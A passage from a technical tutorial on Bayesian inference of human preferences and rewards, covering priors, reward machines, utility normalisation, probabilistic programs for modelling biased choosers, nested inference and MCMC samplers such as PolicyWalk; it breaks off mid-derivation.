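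A prior that pools people in this way is called hierarchical because it has one level for the individual and another for the population. It pulls estimates of an unusual person's utilities towards those of the rest of the population until there is enough evidence that the person differs. Chajewska and Koller suggest using the model to detect when someone's answers are improbable, then asking that person more questions in case fatigue or a misunderstanding caused those answers.

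### Similar outcomes, similar utilities

A Gaussian process replaces the list of weights with a measure of how similar any two outcomes are. It treats the utilities of any set of outcomes as jointly normal, with a higher correlation for more similar outcomes. Suppose the utilities of two flats each have a prior standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Learning that the first flat is 1 unit better than expected raises the estimate for the second by 0.8 and cuts its standard deviation to 0.6. It doesn't change the estimate for a flat whose utility is uncorrelated with the first flat's.

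A Gaussian process prior can represent curved preferences and interactions that nobody specified, and Abbasnejad chose it because the model's capacity grows with the data. He also grouped users into communities, each with its own utility function drawn from a Gaussian process. The prior on communities, a Dirichlet process, doesn't fix their number in advance. In a dataset of car preferences, the resulting communities differed from one another in at least one attribute of the cars they favoured.

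A Gaussian process is efficient because it assumes that utility is smooth, but this assumption makes it poor at capturing sharp exceptions. If a person would never live above a nightclub, a smooth function may still score such a flat nearly as high as the quiet one next door. Far from any observed choice, the estimate falls back to the prior. Exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of outcomes, so ten times as many flats take a thousand times as long. Abbasnejad reduced the computation by keeping only a subset of items, chosen so that the recommended item stays the same.

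### Goals that depend on history

Someone who wants coffee brought to the office values an arrival at the office only if it follows a visit to the coffee machine. A reward that depends only on location can't express this. A designer could add "carrying coffee" to the description of the state, but would have to know beforehand which past events matter to the person's goal.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer the memory from behaviour. Each candidate is a reward machine, which has a few internal states and a table. For each internal state and each label the environment can produce, such as "coffee" or "office", the table gives the next internal state and a reward. In the coffee task, the label "coffee" moves the machine from its first state to its second, and "office" then produces a reward of 1.

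With *n* internal states, *m* labels and *G* possible rewards, there are

$$(nG)^{nm}$$

ways to fill in the table. Three states, three labels and two rewards give about 10 million machines, and a fourth state raises this to 69 billion, though some are the same machine with its states renumbered. To score a candidate, Topper and colleagues combine it with the environment into an ordinary MDP, whose states are pairs of a location and an internal state. The usual Boltzmann likelihood then applies, but planning has to cover *n* times as many states.

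Their prior favours simple machines. Each table entry gives no reward with probability 3/4 and leaves the internal state unchanged with probability 3/5. They search by simulated annealing, a random walk that accepts worse candidates often at first and rarely later. Changing one entry at a time left the walk stuck, so each step can change several. They set the rationality coefficient to 50, which makes the likelihoods so extreme that the prior would stop mattering, so they flatten the likelihood but not the prior. By the end of the search, the log-likelihood has between 1/50 and 1/300 of its nominal weight, so the machine they select isn't necessarily the peak of the posterior that the choice model implies.

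Topper and colleagues tested the method in three small gridworlds, with 100 to 1,000 demonstrations each, and kept the best machine from three runs. An agent trained on that machine matched the demonstrator at reaching a charger without getting wet (average reward 1.0 for both). It did better than the demonstrator at fetching coffee (0.68 against 0.55) and at a version where a stronger cup earned double (2.0 against 1.37). It could do better because its choices, unlike the demonstrator's, weren't noisy. They didn't run the nearest earlier method because it would have had to compare trillions of pairs of candidates.

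These are encouraging results on easy problems. The method requires the labels, the possible rewards and the number of internal states in advance. The agent also acted in the same gridworld as the demonstrator, so a high score doesn't show that the machine would be right elsewhere.

The method also returns one machine instead of a distribution, because, according to Topper and colleagues, it isn't clear what averaging reward machines would mean. One can average the utilities that the machines assign to a particular history, even though averaging their tables wouldn't make sense. Planning for that average is difficult, however, because it requires tracking every machine's internal state at once, and ten machines with three states each have up to 59,049 joint states.

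A reward machine has a fixed amount of memory, so it can't count an unlimited number of gold coins, but a program with a counter can. A prior over programs can be defined with a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions out of attributes, numbers, comparisons and conditions. A possible draw is "if the rent is above 1,500, then −10, otherwise daylight plus twice the garden". Its prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it, so long programs are usually improbable. Such programs can express thresholds and exceptions that weights can't, but only in the grammar's vocabulary. Searching over programs is also harder, because changing one symbol can change the utility of every outcome. Later sections cover language models as a source of candidates and the extreme case of a simplicity prior over all computable utility functions.

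### The scale problem

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the person's preferences the same. But multiplying one candidate's utilities can change which option has the highest average utility across several candidates. Suppose one candidate gives A a utility of 1 and B 0, and an equally likely candidate gives A 0 and B 1. On average, A and B tie. Tripling the second candidate's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, but A now averages 0.5 and B averages 1.5. Boutilier (2003) points out that decisions based on such averages depend on how each utility function is represented.

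Averaging needs a normalisation, a rule for putting the candidates on a common scale, because the multipliers affect the result. Added constants don't, since they raise every option equally. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* defines five normalisations. To see how they differ, suppose a travel assistant has to book one of four holidays. With equal probability, the traveller cares only about the sea (seaside 1, everything else 0) or prefers mountains (mountains 1, city and countryside 0.5, seaside 0). The means and variances below weight the four holidays equally.

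| Normalisation | Quantity set to 1 | Multiplier for the sea-lover | Multiplier for the mountain-lover | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Mean-max | Best minus mean | 1.33 | 2 | Mountains |
| Min-mean | Mean minus worst | 4 | 2 | Seaside |
| Variance | Variance | 2.31 | 2.83 | Mountains |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two random holidays | 2.67 | 2.67 | Tie |

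Min-max assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally under every candidate. Chajewska and colleagues make this assumption when they fix the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the gap as what an agent would pay to take over a decision from an enemy trying to minimise its utility. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objects that it isn't clear why the worst case should matter, and that counting it seems to invite extortion. The rule is also sensitive to extremes. If the sea-lover hated cruises, with a utility of −9, the preference for the seaside would count for a tenth as much.

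Mean-max compares the best policy with a random one, which gives each candidate an equal chance to move the outcome in its favour. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* describes this intuition as appealing but notes that "random policy" isn't well defined. In the holiday example, adding a second, identical seaside resort to the brochure makes both multipliers 1.67 and changes the booking from mountains to a tie. Min-mean depends on the list in the same way.

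*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for normalizing by variance because this most plausibly gives every individual or moral theory an equal say. Variance normalization, too, requires a probability for each outcome. General principles don't easily settle which method to use. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* reports that all the methods it presents, including min-max and mean-max, satisfy the same four axioms, such as continuity and symmetry.

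With β fixed at 1, the Boltzmann choice model already normalises utilities, because the consistency of someone's choices sets the scale. Increasing the utility difference between two options from 1 to 3, for example, raises the chance of picking the better one from 73% to 95%. This assumes that choices are equally noisy under every candidate utility function and in every kind of decision. If they aren't, someone who chooses crisps more carefully than a pension will appear to care more about the crisps.

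Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis relax the assumption by giving the rationality coefficient β a gamma distribution, a standard prior for positive numbers. However, the likelihood of the choices depends only on β times the utility, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves it unchanged. Any distinction between strong preferences and careful choosing therefore comes from the prior.

### Simulating the choices a prior predicts

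A prior is hard to judge from its formula. A better test is to draw candidates from it, simulate the choices each would produce, and check whether real people behave like that.

The flat-hunter's prior from the previous section fails this test. It gave each of 20 weights a standard deviation of 1. If each feature also varies between flats with a standard deviation of 1, the difference in utility between two random flats has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. With β = 1, the simulated hunter picks the better flat more than 98% of the time in half of all pairs, which is implausibly decisive for someone weighing up 20 features. Adding more features makes the simulated hunter even more decisive. Dividing the standard deviation of the weights by √20 lowers the 98% to about 72%.

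Another simulation could offer two flats that differ only in rent. If the prior on the rent weight is symmetric around zero, half of the simulated flat hunters will choose the more expensive one. Fixing the sign of ten such weights would shrink the search space by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. But a few people like noisy streets, so it is safer to give the unexpected sign a low prior probability than to rule it out.

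The same test works for reward machines. With three labels and Topper and colleagues' probabilities, 22% of random tables never leave their first internal state, so they have no memory. Topper and colleagues exclude these by considering only machines that can reach every internal state.

When data on other people exist, they allow a stricter test. Chajewska and colleagues built their prior from four fifths of the women and tested it on the remaining fifth. The predicted loss began well above the actual loss, then converged to it. Their prior was too broad. This is the safer mistake here because it makes the system ask an unnecessary question rather than stop too early.

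## Writing a model of the chooser as a probabilistic program

A probabilistic program that models the chooser has three parts. It draws a utility function at random from the prior, simulates a person who acts on it, and restricts the runs to those that match what the real person did. The first two parts are the same ones used to simulate the choices that a prior predicts. In a probabilistic programming language, the user writes all three parts and an inference engine computes the posterior.

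### A simulator and a condition

The pseudocode below describes the person from the first section, who is standing in a hall with tea one step to the left and coffee two steps to the right.

```
function person(place, reward):
    for step in [left, right]:
        value[step] = plan(place, step, reward)
    return random step, with probability proportional to exp(beta * value[step])

function model():
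    reward = random pick from [likes_tea, likes_coffee, indifferent]
    step = person(hall, reward)
    condition(step == left)
    return reward

posterior = infer(model)
```

The function `plan` returns the optimal Q-value of a step, `person` makes a Boltzmann choice between the steps, and `infer` is the inference engine. Each run of the model produces an execution trace. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) defines a trace as the names of the random choices made during the run, together with their results. This program makes two random choices, one with three possible results and one with two, so it has six possible traces. With β = 1, the three traces in which the person steps left have probabilities of 0.181, 0.103 and 0.167. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.40, 0.23 and 0.37, the same posterior as the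 hand calculation in the first section.

Most changes to the model take a line or two of code and don't require deriving a new formula for the posterior. If β is unknown, the program can draw it at random along with the reward. If the person wrongly believes the café is closed, `plan` can use a map without the café while the rest of the program uses the real one.

Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, explain these ideas using Church, an early probabilistic programming language. Church can express every probability distribution that a computer can calculate. Its `mem` operator makes a random choice once and reuses the result. Without such an operator, a program that looked up a person's taste for tea at every meal would draw a new taste each time.

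### Which engine for which model

The simplest way for an engine to search the traces is the rejection sampler that Freer and colleagues used to define conditioning. Most languages add faster methods. WebPPL, a descendant of Church, runs in a web browser. Stan is a language for Bayesian data analysis, and Gen lets the user program the inference method as well as the model.

| Engine | How it searches the traces | Models it suits | Languages |
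|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Visits every combination of random choices | A few discrete choices, or continuous ones on a coarse grid | WebPPL |
| MCMC over traces | Changes part of a trace, then accepts or rejects the change | Programs whose random choices depend on earlier ones | Church, WebPPL, Gen |
| Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) | Runs many copies and resamples them as observations arrive | Behaviour observed step by step | WebPPL, Gen |
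| Gradient-based samplers | Follow the slope of the log-probability | Many continuous weights and a smooth choice model | Stan, Gen |

The flat-hunter's 20 weights suit a gradient-based sampler, because a small change in any weight slightly changes the probability of each choice. If the model also includes a yes-or-no variable for whether the person plans ahead, that variable has no gradient. A Stan user has to write code that sums over its two values, while a WebPPL user can keep it in the program as a random variable.

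A probabilistic programming language makes models easy to write and change, but it does not by itself make inference fast. The flat-hunter's program would fit on half a page, yet rejection sampling would still need about 10^15 draws for each posterior sample. Goodman and colleagues likewise say that the simple engines in their online textbooks can compute any computable conditional inference, given enough time, but are far from the most efficient.

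### A person who gives in to temptation

Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this case to argue that a model can predict behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. The paper's model gives the simulated person two kinds of systematic error: false beliefs, and plans the person later abandons.

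The abandoned plans come from hyperbolic discounting, which divides a utility that arrives after a delay *d* by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how strong the discounting is. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, they take the $100. The discount rate in an ordinary MDP never produces this reversal, because an extra delay multiplies both sums by the same factor.

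For a person in state *s* considering action *a*, the choice model is

$$C(a;s,d)\propto e^{\beta\,EU_{s,d}[a]},$$

$$EU_{s,d}[a]=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big].$$

Here *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the action the person expects to take there. When the person acts, *d* is 0. A naive agent expects its future self to keep measuring delays from the current moment, so it draws *a′* from *C*(*s′*, *d* + 1). A sophisticated agent knows that its future self will measure delays from the time it acts, so it draws *a′* from *C*(*s′*, 0). In the program, the two agents differ only in whether a function receives `delay + 1` or `0`.

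In the main example, a person crosses a grid that contains a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The naive walker takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the more distant donut branch, and ends up eating donuts instead. Someone who only wanted donuts would have done better to go to the closer branch. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the temptation.

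For example, suppose donuts have a utility of 8, the café has a utility of 15, *k* is 1 and the choices have no noise. These values and the distances are invented.

| Decision | Discounted value of donuts | Discounted value of café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: nearer donut branch 7 steps away, café 10 steps | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Beside the other donut branch: donuts 1 step away, café 3 steps | 4.00 | 3.75 |
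| At the start: nearer donut branch 7 steps away, café 12 steps by the detour | 1.00 | 1.15 |

The naive walker sets off for the café because 1.36 is more than 1.00, and gives in when donuts are one step away. The sophisticated walker foresees this and takes the detour.

These odd routes fit only a narrow range of utilities. If donuts have a utility of 8, the naive walker's route requires a café utility between 11 and 16. Below 11, the walker would have gone to the nearer donut branch, and above 16 they would have walked past the temptation. The detour requires a café utility between 13 and 16.

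To allow for false beliefs, Evans and colleagues replace the known state with the person's own probability distribution over states, which the person updates by Bayes' theorem from what they see. The expected utility then also averages over this distribution. Each candidate in the outer inference is therefore a simulated person with initial beliefs, a utility function, a discounting type (none, naive or sophisticated), a discounting strength and a rationality coefficient. The priors are independent and uniform within fixed limits.

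Evans and colleagues wrote the model in WebPPL and computed the posterior by exact enumeration, with the continuous quantities on a grid. This works for small problems, but ten levels for each of six quantities, combined with three types of agent, would already require computing a plan for each of three million simulated people.

### What the bias terms change

Given the naive walk alone, the model supports two explanations. Either the person's choices are very noisy, or the person is naive and values the café somewhat more than donuts. If the noodle shop is closed and the person may not know it, the detour could also mean that they were heading for noodles and settled for the café.

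The bias terms have their clearest effect over three walks, in which the person eats donuts twice and visits the café once, by the detour. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the person prefers the café, which is a weak conclusion drawn from little evidence. The probability rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. Without time inconsistency, the model infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise, which also makes its predictions of future choices vague.

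Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café, then either the naive walk or the detour. They scored four explanations from 1 to 3. On average, they scored giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

In the second, people saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive walk and 40 for the detour. False beliefs and simple preferences were more common than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation fits the walks only for a narrow range of utilities. Evans and colleagues report that the three highest-scoring explanations were the same for people and the model. This is a fairly easy test, since the only other category was "Other".

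In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% (±7) inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%. The interval includes an even split, so the experiment doesn't establish that most people draw this conclusion. But it does count against the idea that people simply infer that someone most values whatever they choose most often.

The experiments test whether the model's explanations of behaviour match people's. They can't show whether the model finds the walker's real preferences, because the walker was a drawing on a grid and had none. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

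### When the simulated person is also inferring

In the hall program, `plan` is an ordinary calculation, but a simulated person may have to run an inference of their own, for example to guess what somebody else will do. Goodman and colleagues model a tug-of-war in which each player has a fixed strength and is lazy in 10% of matches. They then make laziness a decision by giving each player an inner query about how to act so that their team wins. The outer program infers the players' strengths from the match results, and it has to run the inner queries for every candidate set of strengths it considers.

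Each level of nested queries multiplies the number of simulations. If the outer program tries 10,000 candidates and each inner query takes 1,000 simulations, the total is 10 million. If the players also reason about their opponents' reasoning, another factor of 1,000 brings the total to 10 billion. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, note that such recursion could continue forever, so the basic approach limits its depth.

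Nested simulation also introduces a bias. Suppose β is 5 and one option is better than another by 0.4, so a Boltzmann chooser picks it 88% of the time. If the program estimates this difference from 25 inner simulations, each with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is typically off by 0.2. The predicted probability then averages only 84%, because the formula is curved and overestimates therefore don't cancel underestimates. Using 100 inner simulations raises the average to 87%, but trying more candidates in the outer program doesn't reduce the bias.

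*On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) shows that nested estimates are inherently biased and converge much more slowly than ordinary ones. When an outer program samples from an inner query, the result converges to the correct answer only if the computation per inner call grows with the number of calls. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) derives this requirement and notes that the probabilistic programming systems of the time didn't meet it.

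The bias is an error if the program is supposed to describe a person who knows the exact averages. But a person who imagines 25 outcomes before choosing would pick the better option 84% of the time, and the nested simulation is the right choice model for that person.

Running the inner query once and treating the result as known can give wrong answers, as Tolpin and Dobkin show with an example. Alice wants to avoid Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. Her best policy is always to go to the second bar, which avoids him 55% of the time. With a single run of the inner query, the program draws Bob's bar and then has Alice respond as if she knew his choice. She goes to the second bar only 55% of the time, yet the program calculates that she always avoids him.

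Tolpin and Dobkin also object to a common way of writing planners, which Goodman and colleagues use too. The inner query draws an action from a prior and conditions on the goal being achieved. If Alice wants to meet Bob, and each of them goes to the first bar 55% of the time by habit, Alice goes there 60% of the time under this query. A rational Alice would always go there. Writing a planner as an inference therefore makes a substantive assumption about how people choose.

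### Caching and exact inner solutions

Caching removes much of the repeated work. Evans and colleagues' program calls itself for every action at every future step, which means more than 10^12 calls with four actions and 20 steps. But a grid of 100 squares has only 2,000 combinations of a square and a delay, and the answer for each is always the same, so a program that stores the answers computes each one only once per simulated person. The benefit disappears if the state includes everything the person has seen so far, because few histories repeat.

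Solving the inner problem exactly also removes the bias. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018) proves that there is no general way to turn nested inference into ordinary estimation, except when the program can draw exact samples from the inner query or when the inner query has only finitely many possible inputs. Small grids of states and beliefs satisfy the second condition, which is one reason researchers often use them.

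*A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces memo, a language whose vocabulary includes words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". memo turns a model into operations on large tables of numbers, which graphics processors can carry out in parallel. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* reports that some models run at least 3,000 times faster. Researchers can also fit a model's parameters to behavioural data by gradient descent, because the whole inference is differentiable.

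memo also detects the kind of mistake in the story of Alice and Bob. In a general-purpose language, a programmer can easily mix up a variable in one person's mind with a variable in another's, and the program will still run. memo checks for this and reports an error. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, describe this as the general bargain of specialised languages, which restrict what people can write in exchange for programs that are shorter, faster and free of certain bugs.

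The tables still grow exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, so a 3,000-fold speed-up allows about three more quantities with ten levels each. The memo documentation recommends memo for nested queries, but suggests other languages for some work, such as research on sophisticated inference schemes. For models that don't fit in a table, Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026) bring the same kind of parallel computation to a language in which the user programs the inference.

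### Planners whose choice probabilities nobody can compute

Rejection sampling only has to run the simulated person and check the result, but the faster engines generally need the probability of the observed action under a candidate utility function, which some realistic planners don't provide. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulate people and drones with a path planner from robotics. It grows a random tree of moves from the starting point until one branch has a clear line to the goal, then shortens the resulting path by trial and error. It repeats this process several times and keeps the shortest path. Fewer repeats produce clumsier routes, so the simulated person's mistakes come from limited planning instead of a noise term.

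The planner also avoids a large computation by finding one route, whereas the usual methods for an MDP work out an action for every state. But it makes thousands of random choices to find that route, and many combinations of choices can lead to the same route. Calculating the probability of a route would mean adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to it.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues offer two ways around this, both within MCMC. The first, cascading resimulation, proposes a new goal and runs the planner to get a new route to it. The usual acceptance ratio includes the planner's probability of producing each route, which is unknown. Because the planner also generated the proposed route, these probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. The algorithm only has to compare how well the old and new routes match the observed positions, which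 it treats as noisy measurements of the route. This method is simple, but it wastes computation when most new routes don't match the observed positions.

The second technique, nested inference, estimates the missing probability. For a route *z* and planner inputs *x*, such as the goal and the map, it guesses the planner's internal choices $u_1,\dots,u_K$ from a proposal distribution *q* and averages

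$$\hat p(z;x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(u_k,z;x)}{q(u_k;x,z)}.$$

This is importance sampling inside each step of the Markov chain. The estimate is right on average, and the chain still converges to the exact posterior, provided it stores the estimate for its current state and reuses it until it accepts a new state. Poor guesses only make the chain slower. The earlier bias came from putting an estimated utility inside an exponential. Here the estimate replaces the likelihood itself, so that bias doesn't arise.

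To test this, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated a drone that sometimes travels through a hidden waypoint. They trained a neural network on 10,000 runs of the planner to predict the waypoint from the observed path. With these predictions, the method gave accurate inferences about the drone's goal at a median of 115 milliseconds per sample. Cascading resimulation and a version of nested inference without the network did not give accurate inferences in similar running times. They trained the network on a single map and starting point, so it would presumably need retraining for a new building.

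They also filmed two people walking around tables. The estimated probability that the two were heading for the same place rose from 0.63 after a short stretch to 0.82 after a longer one, and the judgments of 30 human viewers showed a similar trend. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the examples "quite preliminary". A destination is also one of the simplest utility functions, although they note that the planner could account for factors other than distance.

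### A surrogate for a chooser with limited perception

Boltzmann choice can't explain some common patterns even in a one-off decision. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, give an example in which 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% choose a trip to London, both with free coffee. Suppose adding a third option, London without the coffee, raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Under the Boltzmann formula, a new option reduces the share of every existing option by the same proportion, so the share choosing London with coffee could only fall.

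De Peuter and colleagues build on a cognitive model in which the person has stable preferences but perceives them poorly. The person gets a noisy impression of each option's utility and a noisy comparison of each pair of options on each attribute. From these, the person infers the utilities and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. For example, if the options include London with coffee and London without it, the first is clearly better, and that comparison is evidence in favour of London with coffee.

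Computing the likelihood of a choice again requires nested inference, because it averages over everything the person might have perceived and, for each possibility, over the utilities they might infer. De Peuter and colleagues replace both averages with neural networks trained on simulated choices. The first network predicts the expected utilities that the person would infer, and the second predicts the probability of each choice directly from the options, the candidate utility function and the noise settings. Most of the computation happens once, during training, after which scoring a candidate utility function takes a single pass through the second network. On a gambling task, the first network ranked three options in the same order as direct simulation in 92% of cases.

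They then fitted several choice models to four sets of human decisions. The table shows each model's negative log-likelihood on choices left out of the fitting, where lower is better. The context model is a Boltzmann model whose weights shift with the average attributes of the menu. The hybrid adds the same shift to the surrogate.

| Decisions | Boltzmann | Context model | Surrogate | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
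| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Compactness of voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The hybrid did best or joint best on three of the four, but the improvements over Boltzmann choice were only a few per cent. The inferred utility functions differed much more. For the voting districts, separate groups of people had ranked six sets of districts, and De Peuter and colleagues compared these rankings with those implied by each inferred utility function. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, Boltzmann choice scored 0.16, the context model 0.29, the surrogate 0.62 and the hybrid 0.53.

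The context model had predicted the district choices better than the surrogate, but its utility function agreed with the rankings much less than the surrogate's did. A flexible choice model can apparently fit behaviour by adjusting how it models the biases, while still getting the utilities wrong. But some of the surrogate's success may come from its prior. De Peuter and colleagues penalised implausible settings of the choice models for this comparison, and they describe the penalty as essential.

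The surrogate also helped when data were scarce. De Peuter and colleagues used the recorded property choices of 75 people, selecting 25 informative questions for each person and updating the posterior after every answer. After each question, the surrogate and the hybrid predicted the person's remaining choices significantly better than the other models. The context model can learn some of the same effects but needs far more data.

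The networks need many training menus, and De Peuter and colleagues suspect that the result for cars was poor because there were too few. Each network works only for menus of one size, so a surrogate trained on menus of three options can't score a choice among four.

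## Sampling reward functions with Markov chains

Drawing candidates from the prior is wasteful partly because it doesn't use earlier draws to choose later ones. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a single candidate and proposes small changes to it. It keeps the changes that improve the fit to the prior and the observed choices, and some of those that don't. Over a long run, the chain visits each group of candidates in proportion to its posterior probability, so the visited candidates serve as a sample from the posterior. The run may have to be very long.

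### A chain for the tea-drinker

Let *u* be the utility of tea minus the utility of coffee, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person picks tea twice, and β is 1. The posterior is then proportional to

$$f(u)=e^{-u^2/2}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}\right)^2,$$

where the first factor comes from the prior and the second is the likelihood.

| *u* | Prior factor | Likelihood | *f*(*u*) |
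|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.607 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.534 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.776 | 0.105 |

The Metropolis algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Propose a new value *u′* by adding a random amount to *u*, with increases and decreases equally likely.
2. Compute the ratio *f*(*u′*)/*f*(*u*).
3. Move to *u′* with a probability equal to the ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise, stay at *u* and record it again.

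Suppose the chain starts at 0 and the first proposal is 1. The ratio is 0.324/0.250 = 1.30, so the chain moves to 1. If the next proposal is 2, the ratio is 0.105/0.324 = 0.32, so the chain moves to 2 with probability 0.32 and otherwise stays at 1 and records it again.

This rule produces the right frequencies because, once the chain has reached them, it moves between any two values equally often in each direction. Suppose the chain has visited 0 and 1 in the correct proportion, 250 times and 324 times. It accepts every proposal to go from 0 to 1, but only 77% of the proposals to go from 1 to 0. Since 77% of 324 is about 250, equal numbers of moves go each way and the proportion stays the same. In the long run, *u* averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.85, and it is above zero 80% of the time, so the posterior probability that the person prefers tea is 0.80.

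The algorithm doesn't need the normalising constant, the denominator in Bayes' theorem, because it cancels in the ratio. In this example the constant is the area under *f*, which is easy to calculate, but with 20 weights it is an integral over 20 dimensions. An unknown constant in the prior cancels too. Ramachandran and Amir used this in simulated adventure games, where states that differ in one fact, such as whether a door is locked, tend to have similar rewards. They chose an Ising prior, a formula from physics that links neighbouring states and whose normalising constant is usually hard to compute. With this prior, they recovered the rewards significantly better than with priors that treated each state separately.

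If some moves are more likely to be proposed than their reverses, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm corrects for this by multiplying the acceptance ratio by *q*(*u* | *u′*)/*q*(*u′* | *u*), where *q*(*u′* | *u*) is the probability of proposing a move from *u* to *u′*.

How quickly the chain explores depends heavily on the size of the proposed changes. Large jumps mostly land on poor candidates, so the chain stays where it is. Small jumps are usually accepted, but the chain moves slowly because a random walk needs 100 times as many steps to go 10 times as far. If the tea-drinker's chain changed *u* by about 0.01 at a time, it would take about 7,000 steps to move by one posterior standard deviation.

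### PolicyWalk

In an MDP, each ratio requires the optimal Q-values of the proposed reward function, so a chain of a million steps could involve solving a million planning problems. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by reusing the plan from the previous step. It gives each state its own reward and restricts the rewards to a grid with spacing δ.

1. Start at a random grid point *R* and find its optimal policy π.
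2. Pick a neighbouring grid point *R′* at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new rewards *R′*.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π prescribes, run policy iteration, starting from π, to find the new optimal policy. Otherwise, keep π.
5. Move to *R′* with probability min(1, *P*(*R′*)/*P*(*R*)), where *P* is the unnormalised posterior. Otherwise, return to *R* and its policy. Go back to step 2.

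Step 3 is fairly quick because, for a fixed policy, the Q-values are linear in the rewards. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to any action that would do better. Neighbouring reward functions usually have similar optimal policies, so policy iteration normally finishes in a few rounds.

Suppose the person is in the hall, with tea one step to the left and coffee two steps to the right. The reward for reaching the tea is 1, and a proposal raises the reward for reaching the coffee from 1.1 to 1.2. The Q-value of stepping right rises from 0.891 to 0.972, which exceeds the 0.9 for stepping left. The best action changes only in the hall, so policy iteration only has to correct one action. If the person had stepped left once and β were 1, the likelihood would fall from 0.502 to 0.482. With a uniform prior, the chain would accept the proposal with probability 0.96.

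Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two simulated demonstrators, one that had not quite finished learning the task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk inferred rewards that were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and they led to better policies. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so the method tolerated some error in the choice model.

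Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, used a similar chain with continuous weights, starting each round of planning from the previous value function. They inferred the weights from a single snapshot of a room that a person had been living in. An intact vase in the middle of the room, for example, suggests that the person took care to walk around it. In initial experiments the chain was slower and noisier than optimizing directly for the most probable weights, so they dropped it.

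That choice discarded information about uncertainty. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, so the snapshot contained almost no evidence about it. The inferred weight on breaking the vase was near zero, and the robot broke it. A posterior mean would also have been near zero, because the prior was centred at zero. But the full set of samples would have shown that the weight was almost as uncertain as before the robot saw the room, which is a reason for the robot to ask or to go around the vase. Shah and colleagues suggest, as future work, using the full distribution in these ways.

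### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk proposes rewards and then has to work out the Q-values. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the order. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a full set of optimal Q-values and reads the rewards off the Bellman equation:

$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

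Suppose an action has a Q-value of 5 and leads to a state where the highest Q-value is 4. With a discount rate of 0.9, the reward for the action must be 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The proposal already contains the Q-values, so there is no planning problem to solve. For the MDP with 1,000 states and 4 actions from the section on costs, calculating the rewards takes up to 4 million multiplications per candidate, compared with about 260 million for value iteration.

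The Q-values give the likelihood directly, and the rewards give the prior. But the prior is a density over rewards, and the chain moves through Q-values, so the density needs a conversion factor. If $\bar P$ is the matrix of probabilities of going from one state and action to the next under the best policy, then $R=(I-\gamma\bar P)Q$ and

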